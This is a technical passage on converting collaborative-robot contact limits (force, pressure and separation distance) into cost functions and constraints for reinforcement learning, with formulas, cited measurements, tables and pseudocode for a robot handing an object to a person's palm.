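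This discrepancy does not affect the ratio between the clamped and free contact speeds, because the force limit cancels out. Assuming that every contact may be clamped, and using half the moving mass, reduces the permitted speed to 14 per cent of the posture-based speed for the hand and 27 per cent for the chest. A robot that cannot identify which body region it might hit has to treat every contact as contact with the face, which limits it to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. The 0.15 limit is about a tenth of the recalculated speed for the hand, 1.55 metres per second.

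Zanella and colleagues conclude from their model that a robot which recognises body regions and clamping could work more than ten times faster. But if the robot mistakes a clamped hand for a free one and moves at 1.39 metres per second, the formula predicts a contact force of about 900 newtons. They note that most industrial installations lack this kind of perception, partly because the technology is not reliable enough.

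### Measured impacts

In the 2020 study, Svarny and colleagues drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, downwards onto a force-measuring device 934 times. The device was fixed to a table and had the stiffness the standard gives for the hand. In this setup, the standard's formula depends only on speed, so for the UR10e at 0.30 metres per second it gives 318 newtons wherever the arm makes contact.

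At the same speed, the function fitted to the measurements gives about 387 newtons at a point 70 centimetres from the base and 14 centimetres above it, but about 210 newtons at 89 centimetres out and 46 centimetres up. The standard's formula is therefore nearly 20% too low at the first point and 50% too high at the second. A single safety factor that corrected the low estimate would slow the robot unnecessarily where the formula already overestimates the force.

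The fitted function predicts the logarithm of the force from speed, distance from the base and height. Fitting it required measurements at only nine positions and three speeds. At positions and speeds not used in the fit, it underestimated the force by at most 3.6 per cent for the UR10e and 9.3 per cent for the KUKA, and the researchers suggest adding 10 per cent to its predictions. They do not expect it to be accurate for another robot, another contact point on the same arm or another direction of impact.

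Kovincic, Gattringer and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Approach to Safe Quasi-Static Impact Situations*. They feed quantities from a simplified collision model into a learned predictor, train it on measured UR10e impacts and produce a map of the highest safe speeds. They aim to avoid new measurements when the workspace changes, provided the change lies within a range chosen beforehand. Such maps suit a pick-and-place task with known variations. A trained policy may approach a hand from any side and touch it with any part of the arm, so building a map for it would require measuring a sample of all those contacts.

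A smaller test shows why an average force is a weak check. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second, with an average force of 98 newtons and a standard deviation of 44. It estimates that without the extra foam on the measuring device, the average would have been 117 newtons and the standard deviation 53. The paper considers its force estimates conservative and safe because the averages are below the 140-newton limit. But one standard deviation above the corrected average is 170 newtons, so some impacts probably exceeded the limit. Part of the spread came from the measuring device, which is sensitive to exactly where the robot hits it.

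Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, extended the measurements to 2,250 impacts, including some with a 255-kilogram industrial arm. To imitate free contact, in which the body can move, they mounted the force device on a sled, for a total moving mass of 5.3 kilograms. In these tests the force never exceeded 280 newtons, even at 0.7 metres per second, where the formula predicts about 380 newtons for the UR10e.

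The formula sometimes underestimated the force in clamped contact. When the UR10e moved horizontally in one direction on its least restrictive safety settings, the measured force exceeded 280 newtons even at the lowest speed tested, 0.20 metres per second, for which the formula predicts 212 newtons.

The robots in this study could wear a soft, air-filled skin, which absorbs some of the energy. Svarny and colleagues add its contribution to the energy balance:

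$$\tfrac12\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}+\tfrac12 k_s d_s^2$$

Here $k_s$ is the stiffness of the skin and $d_s$ is the distance it can compress. If $k_s$ is 3 newtons per millimetre and $d_s$ is 16 millimetres, fully compressed skin stores 0.38 joules, nearly three times what the hand may absorb under the quasi-static limit. Including this energy doubles the permissible speed of the UR10e in clamped contact from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. At low speeds the skin does not compress fully, so the equation gives no prediction.

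The researchers found that this version of the equation fits the measurements with a skin better overall. For the KUKA, it permits 0.32 metres per second, close to the 0.30 to 0.35 they measured with a passive skin (one that pads the robot but does not trigger a stop). For the UR10e, it can be unsafe. In the same horizontal direction and with the same settings, the force with a passive skin was still at least 280 newtons at 0.20 metres per second, although the equation predicts less than 140 even at 0.26. The passive skin cut the peak force by about 40 per cent in free contact with this robot, but by only 6 per cent on average in clamped contact.

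### Motor force and other omissions

The model treats the robot as a mass that coasts into the person, but a real arm has motors that may keep pushing after contact. Svarny and colleagues tested for this by measuring the impulse, which is force added up over time, until the force peaked. Dividing the impulse by the initial speed gives the mass a coasting robot would need to deliver it. For the UR10e at low speeds, this mass was as high as 60 kilograms, compared with 12.5 kilograms from the configuration-dependent formula and 15 from the standard's formula. The motors and controller probably explain the difference, since the arm's actual mass had not increased. Their contribution would be most noticeable at low speeds, when the arm has little momentum.

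The KUKA provides a more direct comparison. When the researchers switched off both its torque-triggered and skin-triggered stops, clamped impacts exceeded 500 newtons even at low speeds. The formula predicts 173 newtons at 0.20 metres per second.

The controller's reaction can also reduce the force. For the UR10e, the spring model puts the peak about 22 milliseconds after contact with a clamped hand, which may leave time for a response. Connecting the skin to the robot's emergency stop lowered the peak by an average of 56 per cent compared with no skin. But the emergency stop locked the arm in place, so it kept pressing, though with less than 140 newtons. With the ordinary protective stop, the arm bounced back and released the device. The KUKA generally stayed where it had hit, and its sustained force could exceed 140 newtons even with a padded surface. A cost function that uses only the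 formula would give these robots the same score if they had the same effective mass and speed.

The formula also doesn't account for pressure or for a person stumbling after being pushed. Like a cap on kinetic energy, it leaves out the force of slow pressing. If a UR10e moves into a clamped hand at one centimetre per second, the formula predicts about 11 newtons, but the robot's least restrictive safety settings allow a tool force of 250 newtons. A cost function based on this model therefore needs a second term for the force during contact, taken from a simulator or a sensor.

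## Turning the limits into a contact cost

Suppose a simulator or sensor supplies, at every step, the force and the highest pressure on each body region the robot touches. Newtons alone make a poor cost, because 100 newtons is within the limit for a hand and well over the limit for a face. Dividing each reading by the limit for its region puts all regions on one scale:

$$u=\max\left(\frac{F}{F_{\lim}},\;\frac{p}{p_{\lim}}\right)$$

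Here $F$ and $p$ are the force and pressure, and the load ratio $u$ equals 1 at the limit. The formula keeps the larger ratio because, under DGUV's test rules, a robot fails as soon as either value exceeds its limit. Averaging the two ratios would let some harmful contacts pass. For example, if a screw tip of 3 mm² presses into a clamped hand with 10 N, the force ratio is 0.07 and the pressure ratio is 1.75, based on the hand's lowest pressure limit of 190 N/cm². The average is 0.91, which is below the limit of 1.

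Contact area affects the load ratio through the pressure. A sustained push of 150 newtons on the upper arm is at the force limit. Spread evenly over 1 cm², it produces 150 N/cm², which is 0.79 of the lowest pressure limit for that region. The force therefore sets the load ratio at 1.00, and the contact just passes. Over half that area, the same push produces 300 N/cm², and the pressure raises the load ratio to 1.58.

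The pressure ratio has weaker support for impacts, which the Mainz researchers did not test. Leaving pressure out of the cost for impacts would be worse, though, since a fast-moving screw tip would then have a cost near zero.

### Three shapes of cost

The load ratio can become a cost in at least three ways:

$$c_{\text{yes/no}}=\begin{cases}1 & u>1\\ 0 & u\le 1\end{cases}\qquad c_{\text{excess}}=\max(0,\,u-1)\qquad c_{\text{smooth}}=\left(\frac{\max(0,\,u-u_0)}{1-u_0}\right)^{2}$$

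The constant $u_0$ is the load ratio at which the smooth cost begins. The table uses $u_0=0.8$ and a broad contact on a clamped hand, where the limit is 140 newtons.

| Force (N) | Load ratio | Yes/no | Excess | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 126 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 139 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 141 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 210 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 12.25 |
| 280 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 36.00 |

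The yes/no cost is flat on both sides of the limit, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. A method that computes gradients through the simulator learns nothing from it. Most reinforcement learning methods do not need the gradient of the cost, however. They try varied actions and estimate how the average cost changes with the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\Big[C\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

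$C$ is the total cost of one attempt, and the formula does not use its derivative. A yes/no cost therefore works as long as some attempts exceed the limit and others do not. But early in training, when nearly every attempt exceeds the limit, reducing the force from 210 newtons to 141 does not lower the cost. Late in training, when perhaps one attempt in a thousand exceeds the limit, the other 999 provide no information about how to avoid exceeding it again.

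A cost on the excess force solves the early problem because it rises with every newton above the limit. Below the limit it is constant, like the yes/no cost, so a policy can settle at 139 newtons, just below the limit, where a small error in the assumed stiffness of the hand would push the force over.

The smooth cost has a gradient even below the limit, and the gradient grows with the load, from 5 per unit of load ratio at a ratio of 0.9 to 60 at 2.0. The safety term of Mulkana and colleagues, 50 minus the force, has the same gradient at 5 newtons as at 500. Because the smooth cost is so steep at high loads, one very hard contact can dominate a whole batch of attempts. The smooth cost also penalises some touches that the standard allows, so a low $u_0$ may teach the robot to avoid the palm entirely.

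All three costs add up over time, so a long, mild breach can outweigh a short, severe one. Ten steps at a load ratio of 1.1 give a total excess of 1.0, while a single step at 1.5 gives 0.5. The effect is strongest with yes/no costs, which are common in benchmark tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses tasks in which an episode (one complete attempt) lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, this budget would permit half a second above the limit in every handover, however high the force.

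Since the contact limits apply to peaks, a constraint should use the highest load ratio in the handover. The peak may fall between two steps. In the earlier example of a free hand, the force peaked after about 4 milliseconds, whereas a robot acting 50 times a second has steps of 20 milliseconds. DGUV calls for at least 1,000 force readings a second and a filter that removes frequencies above 100 hertz. A cost should use the highest reading within each step after the same filtering.

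### The half-second rule needs memory

*Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a test protocol for collaborative robots from the COVR project, sets the end of the transient phase at 500 milliseconds after first contact. The engineer records the highest force and the highest pressure in each phase and compares each of these four values with its limit.

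Suppose a gripper presses on a hand with a steady 200 newtons. After 0.1 seconds the load ratio is 200/280, or 0.71, and the excess is zero. After 0.6 seconds the ratio is 200/140, or 1.43, and the excess is 0.43. The positions, speeds and force are the same at both moments, so a cost computed only from them would also be the same, even though the excess differs.

This breaks an assumption of the constrained Markov decision process, in which the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ depends only on the current state and action. If the state omits the time since contact began, the learner can only average the excess over the two phases. With equal numbers of samples from each, it would predict about 0.21 for both, which is too high for a tap and too low for a lasting press.

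The remedy is to add a timer $\tau$ to the state:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\min(\tau_t+\Delta t,\;0.5) & \text{if the robot touches the region}\\ 0 & \text{if the contact has ended}\end{cases}$$

The step length is $\Delta t$, and the timer can stop at half a second because the limit does not change after that. Each region needs its own timer. The designer must decide how long the robot must be out of contact before the timer resets. Otherwise, a robot that lifted off for one step every 0.4 seconds could keep the higher limit indefinitely.

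The policy needs the timer as an input, because it has to reduce the force before the limit drops. COVR notes that in slow collisions the force tends to rise almost linearly, without a clear peak, so it may be near its highest when the permitted force halves. The nine numbers in the palm handover include neither the time since contact nor the force, so a policy that receives only these numbers cannot time its release.

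A simpler rule would give free body parts the transient limit and clamped ones the quasi-static limit, but it would never apply the lower, quasi-static limit to a free body part, however long the contact lasted. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)* classes contact with a free body part as transient because it will most likely last less than half a second. That is reasonable to expect of a fixed program, but a learned policy might keep pushing a free hand ahead of the gripper.

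COVR and DGUV both allow the transient limit for the initial peak even when the body part is clamped. If no safety function guarantees that the body part will be released, the cost function should still apply the quasi-static limit from first contact.

Applying that limit to every contact would remove the need for a timer, but according to the two-mass formula it would also halve the permitted speed. This would have little effect on the final approach to the palm, since the measured forces stayed below 10 newtons. It would have more effect on the faster movements before and after the grasp.

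### Several contacts and several regions

A robot can touch a person in more than one place at once. Suppose the gripper presses on the hand with a load ratio of 1.5 while the elbow presses on the chest with a ratio of 1.2. If the cost is the largest excess over 1, it is 0.5, and it stays the same whether the elbow pulls back or presses harder, up to a ratio of 1.5. Adding the excesses instead gives a cost of 0.7, which falls when either load decreases.

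The cost should add up the amounts by which contacts exceed their limits, not their load ratios. If it added up the ratios, three light touches at 0.4 each would total 1.2 and look like a breach, although each is well within its limit.

Two contacts on the same region need different treatment. If two fingertips each press on a clamped palm with 100 newtons, each has a load ratio of 0.71, but together they apply 200 newtons to the hand, a ratio of 1.43. The experiments behind the limits used a single plunger, so they do not show which ratio is right. Adding the forces within a region and taking the highest pressure is the cautious choice.

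A designer can put all regions under one cost budget or give each its own. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, train robots with several constraints at once, which here would mean one for each body region $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

With a single budget for the whole body, a policy can exceed the limits more on one body part if it exceeds them less on another. If the total budget is an average excess of 0.01 per handover, a policy that never overloads the hand could press on the face at twice its limit in one handover out of a hundred. Setting a separate budget for each body part prevents this trade-off.

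Separate constraints for each body region also make learning harder. Ding and colleagues give each constraint its own multiplier, a weight that rises while the average cost is over budget, and its own network to predict future costs. A network for the face would have very few examples to learn from, because contact with the face should be rare. Grouping regions with similar limits would give each network more data. The cost for the head can be even simpler, because DGUV requires the workplace layout to exclude contact with the head as far as possible. A designer could therefore assign a cost to any contact there, however light.

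### Why a budget on average cost is weaker than a limit

Suppose two policies each perform a thousand handovers with a clamped hand. The first exceeds the limit by 1 per cent in a hundred of them, reaching about 141 newtons, and the second exceeds it by 100 per cent in one, reaching 280 newtons. If each breach lasts a single step, the total excess is $100\times0.01=1$ for the first policy and $1\times1=1$ for the second, so any budget on the average excess again allows both policies or neither.

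The other two shapes do worse here. The first policy's cost is a hundred times the second's with the yes/no cost, and about three times the second's with the smooth cost from the table. A budget on either cost would therefore favor the second policy, with its one hard blow. The smooth cost also mixes breaches with near misses, because 144 steps at a load ratio of 0.9 add up to the same cost as one step at 2.0. It is therefore better suited to guiding the learner than to defining the constraint.

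Squaring the excess above the limit reverses the preference and gives the second policy a hundred times the cost of the first. *SteinGate* (2026) similarly applies a smooth function to the total cost of each episode before averaging. Such functions change how much severe breaches count relative to mild ones, but enough safe handovers can still offset a severe breach.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how far average and worst-case costs can diverge. They trained simulated robots with five standard methods on three navigation tasks, ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, and computed the average cost over all episodes and over the worst ten. The average over the worst ten was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on their overall average, so checking that average alone would have identified them. However, one method averaged 19 overall, which is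 within the budget, but 139 over its worst ten episodes. In a further task, another method averaged 8 overall and 76 over its worst tenth.

These tasks penalise robots for events such as entering hazard zones, not for pressing on people, so the ratios do not apply to contact forces. They do show that a policy can meet its average cost budget and still have episodes with very high costs. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can also happen during training, which matters if the robot keeps learning beside people.

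### Constraints on rare contacts

Three other constraints address rare contacts more directly. Let $U$ be the highest load ratio in a handover, and let $C$ be the cost of the whole handover, which here is the highest excess.

A probability constraint limits how often any breach may occur:

$$P(U>1)\le\delta$$

A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of handovers, a quantity known as conditional value at risk (CVaR):

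$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q_C(q)\,dq\le d$$

$Q_C(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of handovers do not exceed. With 100 handovers and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula averages the ten highest costs.

A per-step constraint allows no breach at all:

$$u_t\le 1\quad\text{for every step }t$$

The next table applies these measures to the two policies.

| Measure | 100 breaches by 1% | 1 breach by 100% |
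|---|---|---|
| Average excess per handover | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of handovers with a breach | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average excess in the worst 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average excess in the worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average excess in the worst 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Highest load ratio | 1.01 | 2.00 |

A probability constraint with $\delta$ at 1 per cent would reject the policy with the hundred slight breaches and accept the one with the hard blow, because it counts breaches and ignores their size. The tail-risk constraint takes size into account, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it cannot distinguish the policies, because the worst tenth contains 100 handovers and the single severe one is averaged with 99 harmless ones. To distinguish them, $\alpha$ has to be about as small as the probability of the severe event.

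Narrow tails are hard to learn from. *BCPPO* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the noise in sampled tail gradients can grow in inverse proportion to the share of episodes in the tail. Narrowing the tail from the worst 10 per cent to the worst 0.1 per cent could therefore make the noise a hundred times as large. It may be more practical to use two probability constraints, such as a limit on the probability that the load ratio exceeds 1 and a much stricter limit on the probability that it exceeds 1.5. However, demonstrating that a probability is very small also takes many trials.

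The probability constraint also requires a record of earlier steps, since whether a handover contains a breach depends on its whole course. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a state variable that equals 1 only if every step so far has met the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar binary variable. The handover's state therefore needs one more variable, which changes permanently from 1 to 0 at the first breach.

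The per-step constraint is closest to the standard's wording, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its safety requirement in this form. But no policy can guarantee meeting the constraint around people. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a person who runs into a stationary robot. A designer therefore has to limit the constraint to an agreed range of human movements, or to contacts the robot could have avoided.

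*ProSh* (2025) argues against such strict enforcement with a small example in which the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy chooses at random between two actions, one of which can lead to a total cost above 0.5. A hard rule would block that action and lose its reward. This is a fair objection for costs such as energy use, but for contact with people it is a reason to prefer the hard rule, since the policy with the higher reward would choose at random whether to put a person at risk of a breach.

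Stricter constraints can also stop a robot from doing its task. Tetteh and Fleming tested four kinds of constraint on a navigation task with many hazards, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. As they tightened the constraints, the task reward fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth was still above 130, over five times the budget. But in several simulated walking and running tasks, the robots kept a high reward and a low cost in the worst tenth.

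Tetteh and Fleming link this difference to how often an episode is both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in the walking and running tasks they examined and rare or absent in navigation. All the tasks with good results were of one type, so the explanation is tentative. If it holds, the palm handover is a favourable case because the measured forces were low, although the speed cap was active.

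### A complete cost for the palm handover

The following pseudocode combines these choices. It returns a smooth cost for each region to guide the learner. It also returns a record of whether the handover has stayed within the limits, to be used in a probability constraint.

```
LIMITS: force in N, pressure in N/cm²
              quasi-static     transient
  hand        140, 190         280, 380
  upper arm   150, 190         300, 380
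  chest       140, 120         280, 240
  face         65, 110          65, 110

ONSET = 0.8    load ratio at which the smooth cost begins
GAP   = 0.5    seconds without touch that end a contact
DT    = 0.02   length of one step in seconds

AT THE START OF EACH HANDOVER
  within_limits = 1
  highest_ratio = 0
  for each region r:
    timer[r] = 0
    untouched[r] = GAP

AT EACH STEP
  for each region r:
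    if the robot touched r during this step:
      untouched[r] = 0
    else:
      untouched[r] = untouched[r] + DT

    if untouched[r] >= GAP:
      timer[r] = 0
      cost[r] = 0
      continue with the next region

    if timer[r] >= 0.5
       or (r is clamped and no safety function guarantees release):
      F_lim, p_lim = quasi-static limits of r
    else:
      F_lim, p_lim = transient limits of r

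    F = highest filtered total force on r during this step
    p = highest filtered pressure on r during this step
    u = max(F / F_lim, p / p_lim)

    cost[r] = (max(0, u - ONSET) / (1 - ONSET))^2
    highest_ratio = max(highest_ratio, u)
    if u > 1:
      within_limits = 0
    timer[r] = min(timer[r] + DT, 0.5)

  add timer, F, p and within_limits to the state
  return cost, within_limits, highest_ratio
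```

The table needs a row for every body region the robot arm can reach, because otherwise the robot could hit a missing region without adding to the contact cost. The values for `ONSET` and `GAP` are illustrative and have no basis in the standard.

The code penalizes only contact that has already happened. Penalizing the force predicted from the robot's speed before impact would need a separate term. The code also depends on correct clamping information. If the simulator or sensor wrongly reports a hand clamped against a workbench as free, the code computes a load ratio of 0.89 instead of 1.79 for a brief push of 250 newtons.

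### Margins and uncertain predictions

A robot at work can use the same ratios to choose between actions before it touches anyone. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, express the distance to a force limit as a margin:

$$\rho_F(t)=1-\frac{F(t)}{F_{\max}}$$

The margin is 1 without contact, 0 at the limit and negative above it. A force of 105 newtons on a clamped hand leaves a margin of 0.25. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest similar margins for pressure and other quantities. The smaller of the force and pressure margins equals $1-u$, so the excess cost is how far this margin falls below zero.

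A single predicted margin can mislead when the hand's position or future movement is uncertain. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose testing the lower end of the range of predictions. For each possible action $a$, the robot predicts a value $L_\alpha(a)$ that the smallest margin during the action should fall below in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The robot may choose an action only if $L_\alpha(a)>0$, and otherwise it switches to a predefined fallback, such as stopping.

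Suppose the robot simulates an approach to the palm 1,000 times with slightly different hand positions and movements, and records the smallest margin from each simulation. With $\alpha=0.05$, $L_\alpha$ is roughly the 50th-lowest of these 1,000 values. The robot may proceed if $L_\alpha$ is 0.10, but it must choose another approach or stop if $L_\alpha$ is −0.02, even if the average margin is 0.6.

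The prediction needs checking against real outcomes. If the margin falls below $L_\alpha$ in 12 per cent of validation trials when $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, the prediction understates the risk and the test protects people less than intended. Even a well-calibrated test at 5 per cent could let through up to ten breaches in 200 handovers, and it does not limit how severe they are. A smaller $\alpha$ allows fewer breaches, but confirming a rate of at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials, even if the margin never falls below $L_\alpha$.

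Pagliarani and colleagues calculate force as the magnitude of the vector sum of the contact forces, so opposing forces cancel. If a gripper squeezes a finger with 100 newtons from each side, the margin is 1 unless the designer computes it separately for each jaw. They intend the margin for blunt impacts and sustained contact, and state that clamping and sharp contact need additional criteria. A palm handover can involve clamping if the hand rests on a workbench, and sharp contact if the gripper presses the tip of the screw into the skin.

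## Adding costs for speed and distance before contact

A contact cost is zero until the robot touches someone, so a learner gets few nonzero examples of it. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to avoid obstacles and tested it in 20,000 simulated ten-second episodes. In its stricter mode, the arm's body hit something in 0.42 per cent of episodes, or about one in 240. The controller acts 50 times a second, so a learner with this collision rate would go through roughly 120,000 steps for every episode with a collision.

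The contact cost also comes late. Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and covers 12.5 centimetres before it stops. If it is closer than that to a person standing still, it can no longer avoid contact, but the cost appears only when they touch, up to 12 steps later. The learner needs many such attempts to identify which action was the mistake. A cost on speed and distance can penalise that action immediately.

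### The protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring already has a rule for this. The protective distance is the smallest gap from which the robot can stop before it and the person meet. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the 2016 specification:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

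The table gives the result for the robot above and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes if nobody measures how fast the person is moving.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 |
| $S_r$ | Robot's movement while it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 |
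| $S_s$ | Robot's movement while it brakes steadily | 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.075 |
| $C$ | Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | taken as zero | 0 |
| $Z_d+Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the positions of person and robot | assumed | 0.100 |
| $S_p$ | Protective distance | sum | 0.865 |

The person's movement accounts for about three-quarters of the 0.87 metres, so shortening the reaction or stopping time helps more than slowing the robot without changing those times. The intrusion distance $C$ is zero here, but it can be larger. For light curtains, *Toward Certified Functional Safety* and other work use the rule $C=8(d-14)$, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects, so a curtain that detects objects down to 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres.

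Stopping performance can matter more than speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an example arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres. Its protective distance is only 0.236 metres, before any allowance for intrusion or for uncertainty about the person's position. The stopping figures are optimistic, because steady braking from that speed over 100 milliseconds takes 250 millimetres, which would raise the protective distance to about 0.44 metres.

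Slow perception increases the protective distance a robot needs to keep from people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested four camera-based methods of locating people. The methods' longest delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres. A designer who assumes a delay of 100 milliseconds in training and then installs one of these methods will have trained with too short a protective distance.

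### Turning the distance rule into a cost

The simplest distance cost is the shortfall, $\max(0,\,S_p-S)$, where $S$ is the actual gap. In the example, a gap of 0.5 metres gives a shortfall of 0.365 metres. The cost falls if the robot backs away or slows down, so the learner gets a useful signal well before contact.

Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, solve the same rule for the robot's speed. They assume that the robot brakes at a constant rate $a$ after a reaction time $T_r$, and they combine the uncertainties in a single constant $C$. With $v_h$ as the person's speed towards the robot, the highest permitted speed towards the person is

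$$v_{\text{sep}}(S)=\sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2-2a(C-S)}-aT_r-v_h$$

A negative result means the robot must not approach. The table uses the same example, in which $a$ is 1.67 metres per second squared and $C$ is 0.1 metres.

| Gap (m) | Permitted speed (m/s) | Shortfall at 0.5 m/s (m) | Shortfall at standstill (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.365 | 0 |
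| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.565 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.060 |

The last column reveals a flaw in the shortfall as a cost. If a person reaches to within 20 centimetres of a stationary robot, the robot incurs a cost although it has done nothing wrong. A cost on excess speed avoids this:

$$c_{\text{pre}}=\sum_k\max_j\frac{\max\big(0,\;v_{jk}-v_{\text{allow}}(S_{jk})\big)}{v_0},\qquad v_{jk}=\dot r_j\cdot\frac{h_k-r_j}{\lVert h_k-r_j\rVert}$$

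Here $r_j$ is a point on the robot, $h_k$ is the nearest point of body region $k$, and $S_{jk}$ is the gap between them. The speed $v_{jk}$ is the part of the robot's velocity directed at the person, $v_{\text{allow}}$ is the permitted speed, and $v_0$ is a reference speed such as the robot's maximum. Taking the largest excess for each region avoids counting the same approach once for each of several neighbouring points on the robot.

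This cost is an extrapolation from motion planning, where planners use the rule to choose paths. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) penalises paths on which the robot's speed towards the person would exceed the limit of either operating mode. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) applies the distance rule to a prediction of where the person will be, so the planner avoids routes on which a safety controller would slow the robot. A learner could use the same prediction, but any errors in the prediction would then affect its cost.

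### Combining distance limits with contact limits

Separation monitoring alone brings the robot to a halt near a person, even at speeds that would cause only a harmless touch. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, therefore allow the robot to be moving at contact, provided it has slowed to a speed that respects the contact limit. Their rule for clamped contact is

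$$v\le\frac{d}{T_s}+\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}}$$

The gap is $d$ and the stopping time is $T_s$. The first term is a simplified separation limit for a person standing still, and the second is the contact speed from the two-mass formula.

The example is a robot with an effective mass of 14 kilograms and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds that might hit an upper arm. If the arm is clamped, with a force limit of 150 newtons and a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre, the contact speed limit is 0.23 metres per second. The table compares the speed limits in metres per second.

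| Gap (m) | Separation limit | Contact limit | Higher of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 1.03 |

If the arm is clamped, the contact limit is the higher of the two at gaps below about 0.12 metres; Lucci and colleagues give 0.13. If the arm is free to recoil, the transient limit of 300 newtons and the standard's effective mass of 3 kilograms raise the contact speed to 1.10 metres per second, and the crossover moves out to 0.55 metres, almost five times as far.

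Adding the two speeds works for a stationary person if the robot reacts instantly. At a gap of 0.10 metres, a robot moving at 0.43 metres per second and braking steadily over half a second would touch the arm at about 0.12 metres per second, below the 0.23 allowed. A delay reduces this margin, and the camera system in the study needed about 120 milliseconds per update, so the robot would act on a gap that had already shrunk. If it followed the sum exactly with this delay, it would reach the arm at about 0.30 metres per second, with a predicted force of nearly 200 newtons instead of 150. Using the higher of the two speeds, or subtracting the distance covered during the delay, would be more cautious.

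Lucci and colleagues tested the rule on a two-armed ABB YuMi working opposite a person. The average speed towards the person was 20 per cent higher than with separation monitoring alone and 460 per cent higher than with contact limits alone. The second figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the YuMi already meets the contact limits at full speed and the researchers had cut the permitted values to a tenth so that the limits would restrict the robot. They compared speeds, not contact forces, and the conditions in the three trials were similar but not identical.

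An earlier combination in *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) switched between full speed, reduced speed and a stop. Bricher and Müller likewise reduced the speed in steps, with caps for each body region ranging from 0.05 metres per second for the skull to 0.20 for the thigh. In a screwing task, their best method took 22.8 seconds per cycle, compared with 27.0 with a laser scanner and 35.1 at a constant low speed.

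These times come from one person doing one task, and the distance calculation appears to omit the robot's travel during the camera delay. It allows 5 millimetres for the robot's movement, but a robot heading straight for the person at 1.6 metres per second could cover up to 0.49 metres during even the shortest delay. Some of the time saved may therefore come from a protective distance that was too short.

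For a learner, the combined speed can replace $v_{\text{allow}}$ in the cost above, but the designer should keep the contact cost to cover slow pressing.

### Learned collision avoidance

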